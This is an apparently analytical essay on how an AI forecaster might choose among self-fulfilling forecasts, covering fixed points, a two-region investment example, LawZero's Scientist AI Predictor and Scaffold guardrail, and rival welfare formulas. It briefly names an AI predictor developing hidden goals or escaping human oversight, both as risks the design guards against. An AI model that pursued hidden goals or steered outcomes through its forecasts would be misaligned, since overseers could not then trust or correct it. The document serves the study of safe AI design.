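# Which outcome counts as benign when an AI picks among self-fulfilling forecasts

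## When several forecasts would each come true

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people hear it and react to it. If a respected newspaper predicts a run on a bank, depositors may withdraw their money in response and cause the run. If the newspaper had predicted calm, they might have left their money in the bank, and that prediction would have come true too. Forecasters normally study the facts to find the one correct forecast. Here, either forecast would be correct if published, so further study of the bank's accounts will not decide between them.

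AI systems that answer questions for a large and trusting public could often have to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. One proposal is that an AI should announce whichever one has a benign outcome, but this doesn't settle what "benign" means or who decides.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The sociologist Robert Merton named the phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The paper tells a parable about the Last National Bank, a sound institution in 1932 whose depositors start to believe a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue for their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails. Merton observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, does not affect its orbit. By his definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy must be false at the start. The bank would have survived for years without the rumour, but the prophet can cite the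 collapse as proof of having been right all along.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, loosened that condition because it is often hard to say what the true state of affairs was before anyone acted on a belief. Biggs refers to beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. This wider sense is the useful one for forecasting, because a forecaster may have several possible announcements to choose from, each of which would come true because it was announced, and none of which would be false at any point.

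Economists had met the problem earlier and drawn a gloomier conclusion. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that any authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself, because people would react to it and change the outcome. Adjusting the forecast to allow for the reaction doesn't seem to help, since people would then react to the adjusted forecast, which would need adjusting again, and so on without end.

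The reply came in 1954, from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in one paper and Herbert Simon in another. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which have no influence on events, from public ones, which may have a great deal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a short version of the argument. Suppose the quantity in question lies between 0 and 1. Write q for the forecast and f(q) for the outcome that follows when the forecaster announces q. The map f is the *reaction function*, and it sums up how people would respond to every possible announcement. A forecast q is a *fixed point* when

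f(q) = q,

which is to say that announcing q brings about q. "Fixed point" and "self-fulfilling forecast" are two names for the same thing.

Under mild conditions, there must be a fixed point, a forecast that matches the outcome it causes. The gap f(q) − q cannot be negative at q = 0, because no outcome lies below 0, and it cannot be positive at q = 1, because no outcome lies above 1. If f is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, the gap must therefore equal zero for some q from 0 to 1, and that q is a fixed point. For several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used.

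This also removes the endless regress. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani corrected Roger Buck, who had taken their theorem to require a series of adjusted forecasts that gradually approaches the truth. A forecaster who knows f can instead solve f(q) = q on paper and publish once.

Knowing f is hard, though. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster must know every relevant relationship in the economy and how far people will believe the announcement. Grunberg and Modigliani claimed only that correct public prediction is possible if correct private prediction is. *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) reproduces their conclusion in full. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct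 public prediction may fail to exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

Machine-learning researchers took up the subject in 2020, when Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. Such a forecast can help cause the predicted outcome or help prevent it. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe a bank that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because its model rates the applicant as likely to default. The higher payments then push the applicant into default. A hospital model that flags a patient as likely to return after discharge can have the opposite effect, because the warning prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient well.

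### One fixed point or several

The 1954 argument establishes at least one fixed point. It puts no upper limit on the number. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a bank-run example in which a newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that the run will happen, and the true probability then becomes

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

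The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so the published probability is exactly right only at those three values. A forecast of 0.3, for example, is too high because it reassures enough readers to lower the actual probability to about 0.25.

Several forecasts can each come true only if the outcome responds strongly to the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues note that if a change in the forecast always moves the outcome by less than some fixed fraction of that change, there is exactly one fixed point, so the forecaster has no choice to make. The direction of people's reactions also matters. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a busy road are hermits, so a forecast of heavy traffic tends to make itself wrong. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. In a population of trackers who fully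 believe the forecaster, a correct public prediction can exist even where a correct private one does not, and the main obstacle is then the forecaster's credibility.

The evidence does not suggest that every public forecast provokes a strong enough reaction. Rochberg, summarising a review of research on election polls up to the 1960s, reported no evidence that publishing polls had a large net effect on results, though the review could not rule out small effects. Biggs cites an experiment in which listeners were more likely to download a song if they believed that other users liked it. Biggs regards such experimental effects as a lower bound, because people in experiments tend to suspect a trick. Several fixed points are most likely where each person has a good reason to do what the others are doing.

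*Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (2018) proves that, in a large population sharing a facility, a forecast of the users' aggregate behaviour alone can be self-fulfilling. The paper also proves that such a forecast can settle which of several equilibria the users end up in, without telling each person what to do.

When several forecasts would each come true if announced, someone or something has to choose which of these fixed points to announce. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. An announcement of 0.1 or 0.9 would come true, and so would 0.8, though precariously. Her question gives no reason to prefer any of these, so "choosing among them is an act". This is awkward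 for designs such as Scientist AI, whose appeal is that the system predicts and does not act. A *selection rule* is any procedure that settles which of several fixed points the forecaster announces. It could be a committee vote, a coin toss, or a line of code that always returns the lowest number.

### A forecast of where investment will go

In a hypothetical country with two equally large regions, A and B, an AI that investors trust forecasts the share of new investment that will go to region A, with the rest going to region B. The investors are trackers, meaning that they want to invest where others do, because suppliers and skilled workers will gather there.

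Their reaction function has three steps. Region A receives a share of 0.4 if its forecast share is below 0.5, 0.6 if the forecast is at least 0.5 but below 0.75, and 0.9 if the forecast is 0.75 or more. A population would react this way if 40% of the money always went to region A, 10% always went to region B, 20% went to A only if the forecast was at least 0.5, and 30% went to A only if the forecast was at least 0.75.

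| Forecast announced | Share that results | Fixed point | Welfare of region A | Welfare of region B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 up to 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.75 or more | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 |

The fixed points are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, where the forecast error is zero. Any other forecast is wrong. For example, a forecast of 0.7 leads to a share of 0.6, and a forecast of 0.8 leads to a share of 0.9.

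The example stipulates the welfare figures, which measure how well the people of each region fare. It assumes, for instance, that the two regions do equally well at a share of 0.4, where region B gets most of the money. As the share rises, region A gains and region B loses. If the AI published nothing, investors would have to guess what the others would do, and the share would be 0.55.

The 1954 theorem requires continuity, so it does not cover this reaction function, which jumps at 0.5 and at 0.75. Fixed points can exist without continuity, though, and anyone can check the three here by hand. Heitzig also mentions a theorem of Knaster and Tarski that guarantees a fixed point under monotonicity instead of continuity. It applies to the investors' reaction function because a higher forecast never lowers the share.

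The steps also mean that none of the forecasts in the investment case can be ruled out as too fragile. In Heitzig's start-up case, one might discard 0.8 because a slightly different announcement would send the outcome elsewhere. In the investment case, announcing 0.42 by mistake instead of 0.4 still leaves the share at 0.4, and errors of the same size around 0.6 and 0.9 don't change the outcome either.

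### Neither a lie nor a gap in knowledge

An AI can pick among these forecasts and still be honest. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, so a report is honest if it equals what the forecaster believes will happen given that report. By this standard 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are all honest, but 0.55 is not. 0.55 would be correct as a private prediction, because that is the share if the AI keeps quiet, but publishing it would move investors to 0.6 and make it wrong.

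A forecast that comes true can still leave a false impression. Biggs reserves the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for cases in which at least some of those involved misread the order of causes, as depositors do when they conclude that the bank was doomed anyway. Driving on the left in Britain does not qualify, because every driver knows that the only reason to do it is that the others do. Investors who hear "0.9" may well conclude that region A has better prospects of its own, when much of the money is going there because of the announcement. The AI could correct that impression by disclosing the other two fixed points, but this might also change how investors react, and it would not tell anyone which of the three to expect.

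This uncertainty differs from the kind forecasters usually face. A meteorologist who gives a 60% chance of rain lacks information, and better measurements would push the figure towards 0 or 1. The AI in the investment case knows the reaction function exactly and has nothing left to measure. Before the announcement, there is no fact about which of the three shares will result, because that depends on the announcement. Giving probabilities does not help, because investors would also act on a forecast of "one chance in three of each", and their reaction would produce its own result. A real forecaster would have only an estimate of the reaction function, but removing that ordinary uncertainty would still leave three candidates.

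Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a predictor can do well: *learning*, or fitting the world as it currently is, and *steering*, or moving the world to a state that suits the prediction. In the investment case, the learning is complete and only steering remains. Accuracy gives no guidance about where to steer when every candidate forecast would have zero error, although training for accuracy may still tilt a real model towards one of them. In a related result, Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, uses learning theory to show that a forecaster can always efficiently find predictions that shape social outcomes and still match them on average. Such predictions can be very undesirable, even judged only as predictions. In one of Perdomo's constructions, they pass every test of calibration but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

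Rochberg asked in 1967 whether a national leader could implement policies by making the right prediction at the right time. An AI that announces 0.9 instead of 0.4 does much the same thing, because it moves half of the country's new investment to region A without a law or a subsidy.

The choice looks easy when it affects only one person. AlexMennen's 2018 post *When wishful thinking works*, which credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, considers a patient whom a placebo will cure only if the patient believes it will. Belief and disbelief would each prove correct. "You get to pick", AlexMennen writes, and the sensible pick is the belief with the highest expected utility, meaning the one whose expected consequences the patient values most. The patient bears all the consequences and has only their own wishes to consider. The investment forecast, however, affects two regions, and the share that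 is best for region A is worst for region B. All three forecasts would come true, so on what grounds could anyone call one of them benign?

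## Three meanings of a benign outcome

In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the newspaper's AI could correctly publish a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run. Almost anyone would call 10% the benign forecast, but they might mean that it keeps a disaster unlikely, that it leaves depositors better off and nobody worse off, or that it leads to the best outcome once everyone's interests are weighed together. The 10% forecast is benign in all three senses, so nobody has to say which one they meant, but in the investment case each sense favors a different forecast.

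### Harmless, Pareto better and best overall

An outcome is *harmless* if no specified harm becomes too likely. It is *Pareto better* than another outcome if at least one person or group does better and none does worse. It is *best overall* if it ranks first when someone weighs all the gains and losses.

Suppose "harm" in the investment case means a region's welfare falling below 2. Forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 are then harmless, but 0.9 is harmful because it leaves region B with a welfare of 1. None of the three outcomes is Pareto better than another, since every rise in the share helps region A and hurts region B. If "best overall" means the highest total welfare, the harmful forecast of 0.9 is best, with a total of 11 against 10 for 0.6 and 8 for 0.4.

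Anyone using one of these standards has to make a few decisions first. To call an outcome harmless, they have to decide what counts as a harm and how likely is too likely. They also need a baseline, because most harms have some chance of happening whatever the AI announces, and people usually object to the added risk, not the total.

Whether one outcome is Pareto better than another depends on who counts. A speculator who has bet on the bank's shares falling loses money if the depositors stay calm. If the speculator counts, the 10% forecast is not Pareto better than the 90% one. In the investment case, 0.9 would be Pareto better than both alternatives if only region A counted. Counting individuals instead of regions makes the standard much harder to meet, because some of region A's tenants may face higher rents even as the region's welfare rises from 4 to 10. The comparison also depends on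 the baseline, which could be the other fixed points or the outcome with no forecast.

Calling an outcome best overall requires the same decisions about who counts, plus a decision about how much one group's gains offset another's losses. For example, moving from 0.6 to 0.9 gives region A 3 more and region B 2 less, and whether that is an improvement depends on how the two are weighed. The harmless standard is attractive to designers because it can often avoid this question.

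### The Scientist AI design

The most developed current proposal uses harm as its standard. It comes from LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two main parts, the Predictor and the Scaffold.

The Predictor receives a statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a 0.05 probability that it will rain in Montréal on 1 January 2030. Training pushes the Predictor towards the probabilities that a fixed body of evidence supports. Training never rewards it for the effects of its published answers, so it should have no reason to try to influence the world. It also has no reason to prefer a good outcome to a bad one, and LawZero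 acknowledges that the training does not produce "a saint".

The Scaffold is program code that calls the Predictor and controls what the public sees. It can release the Predictor's answer, or withhold it and return a "no prediction" symbol instead. Any preference about outcomes is supposed to be written in this code, where people can read and audit it.

The investment forecast fits this format if the statement y is "a randomly chosen dollar of new investment will go to region A", whose probability equals region A's share. With Q for the Predictor's estimate and x for the context, the Scaffold looks for a forecast q that satisfies a consistency condition:

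q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

The "do" marks an intervention, so the Predictor treats the release as a cause of later events and not as evidence about earlier ones. Releasing 0.9 should change its estimate of where investors will put their money next year, but not its estimate of how good region A's roads already were. The test is the fixed-point condition f(q) = q, with the Predictor's estimate in place of the true reaction function. If no value passes, the Scaffold can release the one with the smallest mismatch.

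The Predictor's task is well defined even when there are several fixed points. It can estimate what would follow from releasing 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9, and each question has one answer. As Heitzig observes, the multiplicity arises at the Scaffold, which has to choose among the fixed points. The design therefore moves the choice out of a neural network and into readable code, which helps anyone worried about hidden goals, though somebody still has to decide how that code chooses.

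Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to make every such choice by explicit, audited criteria. Acceptable criteria include measures of accuracy, such as calibration and the size of the mismatch in the consistency condition. They also include predicted harm, so the Scaffold may prefer the fixed point with the lower predicted probability of a harmful event. Since accuracy cannot separate the three investment forecasts, the Scaffold has to choose among them by predicted harm.

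### How the guardrail measures harm

The system's designers write a description of the harmful event, H, which either happens or doesn't. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a normative decision that humans should make, and they do not try to settle what H should contain. Their examples include a system escaping human oversight, a single actor gaining economic or political resources beyond a specified threshold, and severe mental-health harm to some number of previously healthy users. None of these would obviously cover a region that loses most of its investment, so the designers would have to add that to the description.

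Before releasing a forecast, the Scaffold uses the Predictor as a *guardrail*. The Predictor estimates the probability of H if the Scaffold releases q, and again if the Scaffold gives no prediction. The comparison uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and the test is

rise = log-odds of H with release − log-odds of H without release.

If the rise reaches a threshold α, the Scaffold withholds the forecast.

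Suppose that H has a 2% chance without the forecast and a 3% chance with it. The log-odds rise from about −3.89 to −3.48, or by about 0.42. The guardrail would release the forecast if its threshold were 0.5 but withhold it if the threshold were 0.4. A rise of 0.42 multiplies the odds by about 1.5 wherever it starts, so a step from 2% to 3% counts about the same as a step from 50% to 60%. The guardrail is therefore very strict about rare events. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it raises the log-odds by 2.3 and would fail either threshold. This strictness seems right if H is a catastrophe, but less so if H is a bad year for one region's builders.

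Small rises can also add up. If ten forecasts each raised the log-odds of H by 0.4, and the effects accumulated, the probability of H would go from 2% to about 53%, even though each rise was below a threshold of 0.5. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole series of releases, and say that anyone deploying the system must show how the individual rises combine.

The guardrail compares a forecast with silence, whereas the preference for the less harmful fixed point compares forecasts with each other. Suppose H is a national power failure, with a probability of 2% if the Scaffold stays silent or announces 0.4, 2.1% if it announces 0.6, and 3% if it announces 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, all three forecasts pass the guardrail. The preference for less harm then selects 0.4, which carries the lowest risk. A difference of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of H would therefore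 decide where a fifth of the country's new investment goes. An explicit criterion like this can be easy to audit, but it would ignore the welfare of the two regions and most other things people care about.

The estimate of harm may be uncertain, so Heitzig suggests giving the guardrail a range of probabilities and testing the upper end. The guardrail could then release the forecast, withhold it, or defer the decision. If the chance of H is 2% under silence and between 2% and 4% after release, the upper end gives a rise in log-odds of about 0.71. A threshold of 0.5 would then stop a forecast that would pass if the estimate were simply 3%.

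LawZero's safety case does not guarantee that the released forecasts will be benign. According to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), it addresses the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals, but not deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. An honest Predictor could work inside a Scaffold that announces 0.9, and this would not count as a failure under the safety case if H did not mention struggling regions.

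### A harm filter on the investment forecast

A simpler *harm filter* rejects any forecast whose predicted outcome contains the harm specified in H, without comparing that outcome to what would happen if the AI gave no forecast. Which forecasts it rejects depends heavily on how H is worded.

| Harm specified | Forecasts rejected | Forecasts left |
|---|---|---|
| A region's welfare is below 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
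| A region's welfare is below 4 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A region's welfare is below 5 | 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 | None |
| Total welfare is below 9 | 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.9 |
| A region is below 2, or the total is below 9 | 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Total welfare is below 11 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.9 |

Defining H as "region B gets less than 2" has the same effect as the first row, because only region B ever falls that low. Defining it as "total welfare is below 9" instead rejects 0.4, the forecast that treats the regions equally. Both sound like reasonable definitions of harm. A designer could get any of the three forecasts by choosing the right definition, although "total welfare is below 11" is hardly a harm in the ordinary sense, since it rules out every forecast except the one with the highest total.

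The filter and LawZero's guardrail can also give different results for the same H. With a floor of 5, the filter rejects all three forecasts because none meets it. If silence would also leave a region below 5, the guardrail passes all three, because H is certain either way and releasing a forecast doesn't make it more likely. "Harmless" can mean that the outcome contains no harm or that the forecast doesn't make harm more likely, and designers need to say which they intend.

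### The case for asking only for harmlessness

People who disagree about the best outcome can often agree about catastrophes. A resident of region A may want 0.9 and a resident of region B 0.4, and they may never settle which is fairer. But neither wants a famine or a banking collapse, and they could both accept a list of such events. This makes H much easier to write than a full ranking of outcomes.

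In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause a harm on the designers' list. The Scaffold returns "no prediction". Few people would dispute this outcome, since approving of it doesn't require deciding what a good society looks like.

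The standard also needs less information. To apply a floor of 2, one needs to know only whether each region is above or below it, without weighing region A's gains against region B's losses. The standard can also tolerate some vagueness. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to consider several readings of H at once. If H mentions "serious damage to a regional economy" and it is unclear whether a welfare of 1 qualifies, that doubt raises the estimated probability of H and makes the Scaffold more likely to withhold 0.9.

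I think this case is strong for catastrophes and gets weaker as the stakes become more ordinary.

Most events that everyone rejects are ones that none of the candidate forecasts would cause. In the investment case, a floor of 1 would be easy to agree on but would rule out nothing. A floor of 2 would rule out region A's favourite outcome, so region A's residents have a reason to oppose it.

Even the toxin example assumes some values. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) reports the objection that a safe question-answering AI must already be less helpful to an attacker than to a defender, which assumes some success in aligning it with human values.

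### Disputed harms

People who agree on the facts of a case may still disagree about whether anyone was harmed. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, trace many of these disputes to a definition of harm that leaves out a default level of utility. Roughly, they count an event as harming someone if it causes an outcome with lower utility for that person than the default. The default can vary with the context, and people can disagree about it.

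One example from Beckers and colleagues is a hospital whose AI system reads brain scans more accurately overall than human doctors do. The system misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this result with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that the fair comparison is with other outcomes possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat a dispute over euthanasia the same way, as a disagreement about the default for a patient in great pain.

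The definition of harm in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) requires the practitioner to choose a default action, just as a medical researcher must choose which treatment to compare a new drug with.

In the investment case, region B's residents could set their default at 4, their welfare under a forecast of 0.4. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 would then both count as harming them. Region A's residents could set their default at 7, and then a forecast of 0.4 would count as harming them. The reaction function and welfare figures are the same in both cases, and only the choice of default differs.

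LawZero's guardrail uses silence as its baseline, which can clash with ordinary judgments about harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. Most people would say the drone harmed the refugees, even though they would have died anyway. A test that only compares the chance of death with and without the bombing would show no increase. Likewise, the guardrail could pass a forecast that sets off a bank run if another rumour was about to set one off anyway. A defender of the guardrail can fairly answer that its job is to decide what to release, not to assign blame, and that withholding the forecast would have saved nobody.

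### When withholding is not the cautious option

If every forecast fails the test, the Scaffold withholds them all. Bengio and colleagues say their framework assumes that withholding is the conservative choice, and that cases where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis of the threshold.

Self-fulfilling forecasts can easily produce such cases. Suppose a rumour about the bank is already spreading, and silence from the newspaper's AI would leave an 85% chance of a run. Announcing 90% raises the log-odds of a run by about 0.46, so a threshold of 0.5 would allow it, even though a forecast of 10% would also have been self-fulfilling. An AI that preferred the less harmful fixed point would announce 10%, but Bengio and colleagues permit that preference without requiring it. Silence may also carry information, since depositors who know that the system holds back frightening forecasts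 could take "no prediction" as a reason to queue for their money.

In the investment case, the share is 0.55 if the AI gives no forecast. A floor of 5 rules out every forecast, but it doesn't ensure that both regions reach 5 when investors have to guess.

A lower floor has the opposite problem, because more than one outcome can meet it. Both 0.4 and 0.6 meet a floor of 2. Region A would have 3 more under 0.6, and region B would have 1 more under 0.4. Both outcomes are harmless by the agreed definition, so choosing between them requires a further judgment about which is better.

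## How rules for choosing the best outcome build in values

A floor of 2 on each region's welfare allows two forecasts, 0.4 and 0.6, so an AI that has to publish one number needs a further rule. It could use a formula that scores each outcome by how well people fare, then publish the forecast whose outcome scores highest. Economists have several such formulas, which are precise and easy to program. Choosing one of them is still a value judgment, even though two programmers who apply the same formula to the same figures will get the same answer.

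The argument against that conclusion has four premises:

1. Several fixed points can survive any filter that people agree on.
2. Often none of the survivors is Pareto better than the rest.
3. A rule that always names one forecast must then rank gains to some people against losses to others.
4. Such a ranking is a value judgment.

If all four premises were true, every rule that always gives an answer would contain a value judgment, whether or not its author intended one. The premise about ranking gains against losses needs the most revision.

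### What an agreed filter leaves behind

The filters that are easiest to agree on rule out very little, so several fixed points can pass one. But a filter may also leave only one fixed point. In the bank example, a filter against likely bank runs would leave only the 10% forecast.

The next fallback is the Pareto test. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, points out that it requires only each person's ranking of the outcomes, without comparisons between people or measures of how strong their preferences are. But the test rarely narrows the options to one. For example, giving all the goods to one person who always wants more passes the test, because any other division would make that person worse off.

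The Pareto test does sometimes settle the matter. Suppose a forecast of 0.6 gave region A a welfare of 11 and region B a welfare of 5. Both regions would then do better under 0.6 than under either alternative. Choosing 0.6 would still rest on the value judgment that an outcome is better if everyone does better. An egalitarian who objected to the gap between 11 and 5 might reject that judgment, but few others would.

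Agreement is also possible in some cases that the Pareto test doesn't settle. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) compare two outcomes worth (15, 10) and (1, 11) to a pair of players. The first player prefers (15, 10) and the second prefers (1, 11), so neither outcome is Pareto better. But the worse-off player gets 10 under (15, 10) and 1 under (1, 11), and the better-off player gets 15 rather than 11. Any formula that treats the players alike will therefore choose (15, 10), and anyone who insists on (1, 11) is asking for special treatment.

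In the investment case, no forecast is best for both regions. As the forecast rises, the worse-off region drops from 4 to 3 to 1, while the better-off region climbs from 4 to 7 to 10. How often real forecasts divide people like this is an empirical question.

### Three formulas, three forecasts

Write a and b for the welfare of regions A and B. Three formulas dominate the literature:

- The *total*, a + b, is the utilitarian measure.
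- The *minimum*, the smaller of a and b, is the egalitarian measure. The rule that maximises it is a version of the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle.
- The *Nash product*, (a − d₁)(b − d₂), comes from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. It multiplies each side's gain over a baseline (d₁, d₂), which in bargaining is what each side gets if the talks fail.

With a baseline of (0, 0), the investment case comes out as follows.

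| Forecast | Region A | Region B | Total | Minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | **4** | 16 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | **21** |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | **11** | 1 | 10 |

Each formula picks a different forecast, and each can reasonably be defended. Maximising the total also maximises average welfare, but it ignores how welfare is distributed. As Endriss notes, the total ranks an outcome that gives one person 101 and another person 0 above one that gives them 50 each. Maximising the minimum considers only the worst-off region, so it would keep both regions at 4 even if region A could rise to 1,000 while region B lost a tenth of a point. The Nash product is a compromise between the two. It responds to proportional changes, so it ranks (4, 4) above (2, 6), which have the same total. Moving from 0.6 to 0.9 raises region A's welfare by 43% and cuts region B's by 67%,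 so the product falls.

The total also depends on an implicit choice of weights. Suppose someone thinks that region B's welfare should count for more, perhaps because its people are much poorer, and multiplies it by w before adding. The forecast with the largest total is still 0.9 if w is below 1.5, but it is 0.6 if w is between 1.5 and 3, and 0.4 if w is above 3. With w = 4, the totals for 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are 20, 19 and 14. Whoever sets w can therefore get any of the three forecasts. The good argument for setting w to 1, that everybody should count equally, is a moral one.

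A formula for choosing the best outcome ranks gains against losses. Choosing to announce 0.6 rather than 0.9 because it is better overall implies that region B's loss of 2 outweighs region A's gain of 3, even if the programmer never wrote that down.

The argument applies only to rules that choose a forecast *because its outcome is best overall*. Such a rule must rank some people's gains against other people's losses whenever no outcome is best for everyone. A coin toss or an instruction to announce the lowest number also always selects one forecast, but neither makes that comparison. Rules that don't refer to welfare may carry values in some other way, but this argument doesn't prove that they do.

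### What the numbers have to mean

The welfare figures in the investment example are assumed. In practice someone would have to produce them, and the two regions' statisticians might use different scales. The next table keeps region A's figures the same and changes only the scale used to record region B's welfare.

| Region B's figures for 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 | Largest total | Highest minimum | Largest Nash product |
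|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 (the original) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 16, 12, 4 (multiplied by 4) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2, 1, −1 (lowered by 2) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 9, 8, 6 (raised by 5) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Nothing changes for the people of region B from row to row. They always like 0.4 best and 0.9 least, yet every formula's pick changes at least once in the table.

Lowering region B's figures by 2 is the same as measuring gains from a baseline of (0, 2) instead of (0, 0). That would make sense if region B would have a welfare of 2 without any new investment. The Nash products are then 4 × 2 = 8 for a forecast of 0.4 and 7 × 1 = 7 for a forecast of 0.6, while a forecast of 0.9 leaves region B below its baseline. So the chosen forecast changes from 0.6 to 0.4 because somebody revised their estimate of where region B started or their view of what it was entitled to.

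Endriss sets out the pattern behind the table. Moving one side's zero point never changes which outcome has the largest total, but stretching one side's scale can. The reverse holds for the Nash product, and either change can affect which outcome has the largest minimum. Some rules treat people alike, respect unanimity, disregard anyone the choice doesn't affect, and never count a transfer that reduces inequality as a change for the worse. Under mild technical assumptions, the total is the only such rule that is unaffected by shifts of the zero point, and the Nash product is the only one that is unaffected by changes of scale. Deciding which features of the numbers are meaningless therefore largely determines which forecast to announce.

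Engineers face the same problem when they measure how much a system loses by letting its users act selfishly. In an example from *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026), rescaling one player's payoffs changes the measured loss when it is calculated from the total payoff, but not when it is calculated from the Nash product.

These rules raise the problem of *interpersonal comparison of welfare*, which is whether it makes sense to compare how well off different people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes several kinds of comparison. A *level* comparison determines whether one person is at least as well off as another. A *unit* comparison measures the size of one person's gain against another person's loss. The minimum requires comparable levels, because it depends on who is worse off. The total requires comparable units.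 The Nash product doesn't require a common unit, but it does require a baseline for each side.

Economists have disagreed for decades about whether one person's utility can legitimately be compared with another's. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes both sides. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", while John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that we can meaningfully compare and add up people's utilities. Arrow proved that without such comparisons, no method of ranking three or more options can meet all five of these modest conditions: it handles every possible combination of individual preferences, returns a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, ranks any two options without regard to the others, and does not simply copy one person's preferences. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue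 that the most promising way out is to allow richer information about welfare, including comparisons between people.

### Attempts at a neutral scale

A designer might get a common scale without making a moral decision by giving each region's worst outcome a score of 0 and its best a score of 1. Region A then scores 0, 0.5 and 1 as the forecast rises, and region B scores 1, 0.67 and 0. The sums are 1, 1.17 and 1, so the middle forecast, 0.6, scores highest.

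This method assumes that going from worst to best matters equally to both regions, although the original figures put 6 points at stake for region A and 3 for region B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry that people with expensive tastes, who are very hard to satisfy, could end up with a claim on more resources. The method also can't choose between the two remaining forecasts when a harm filter has removed 0.9. Region A's scores are then 0 and 1, region B's are 1 and 0, and each forecast's total is 1. The same tie occurs whenever two groups disagree about which of two options is better, however much either group has at stake.

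Another idea is to measure welfare in money, by asking how much people would pay for each outcome. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) points out that the utilitarian total is then identical to economic surplus, which economists routinely use to assess policies. Money provides a common unit, but richer people can offer more of it for the same benefit. If region B's residents were rich enough to offer twice as much money as region A's for each point of welfare, the totals would be 12, 13 and 12, and the AI would announce 0.6. If the two regions were equally rich, it would announce 0.9. Measuring welfare by willingness to pay therefore gives people weight according to their wealth, a value judgment that needs justification and that some economists are willing to defend.

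The difficulty of comparing people's welfare also depends on what welfare consists of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comparisons are hardest to justify if welfare is a feeling that each person knows only from the inside, and easier if it consists of resources or of what people are able to do. An AI could compare regional incomes or life expectancies without much difficulty, but someone would first have to decide that the forecast should promote income or life expectancy.

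### Could the facts settle the ranking?

If a breakthrough in measurement led everyone to accept that a welfare of 4 in region A meant the same as a welfare of 4 in region B, the ranking might seem to be a factual matter.

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) comes close to such a breakthrough. It derives a common unit of utility for a restricted class of preferences and proves that a social planner who meets certain conditions must rank outcomes by total utility. In the investment case, that would mean choosing 0.9. But one condition allows the planner to use only differences in welfare, not levels, which rules out ranking outcomes by the minimum. Anyone who thinks region B deserves priority *because* it would be down at 1 will reject that condition, and no measurement could prove them wrong.

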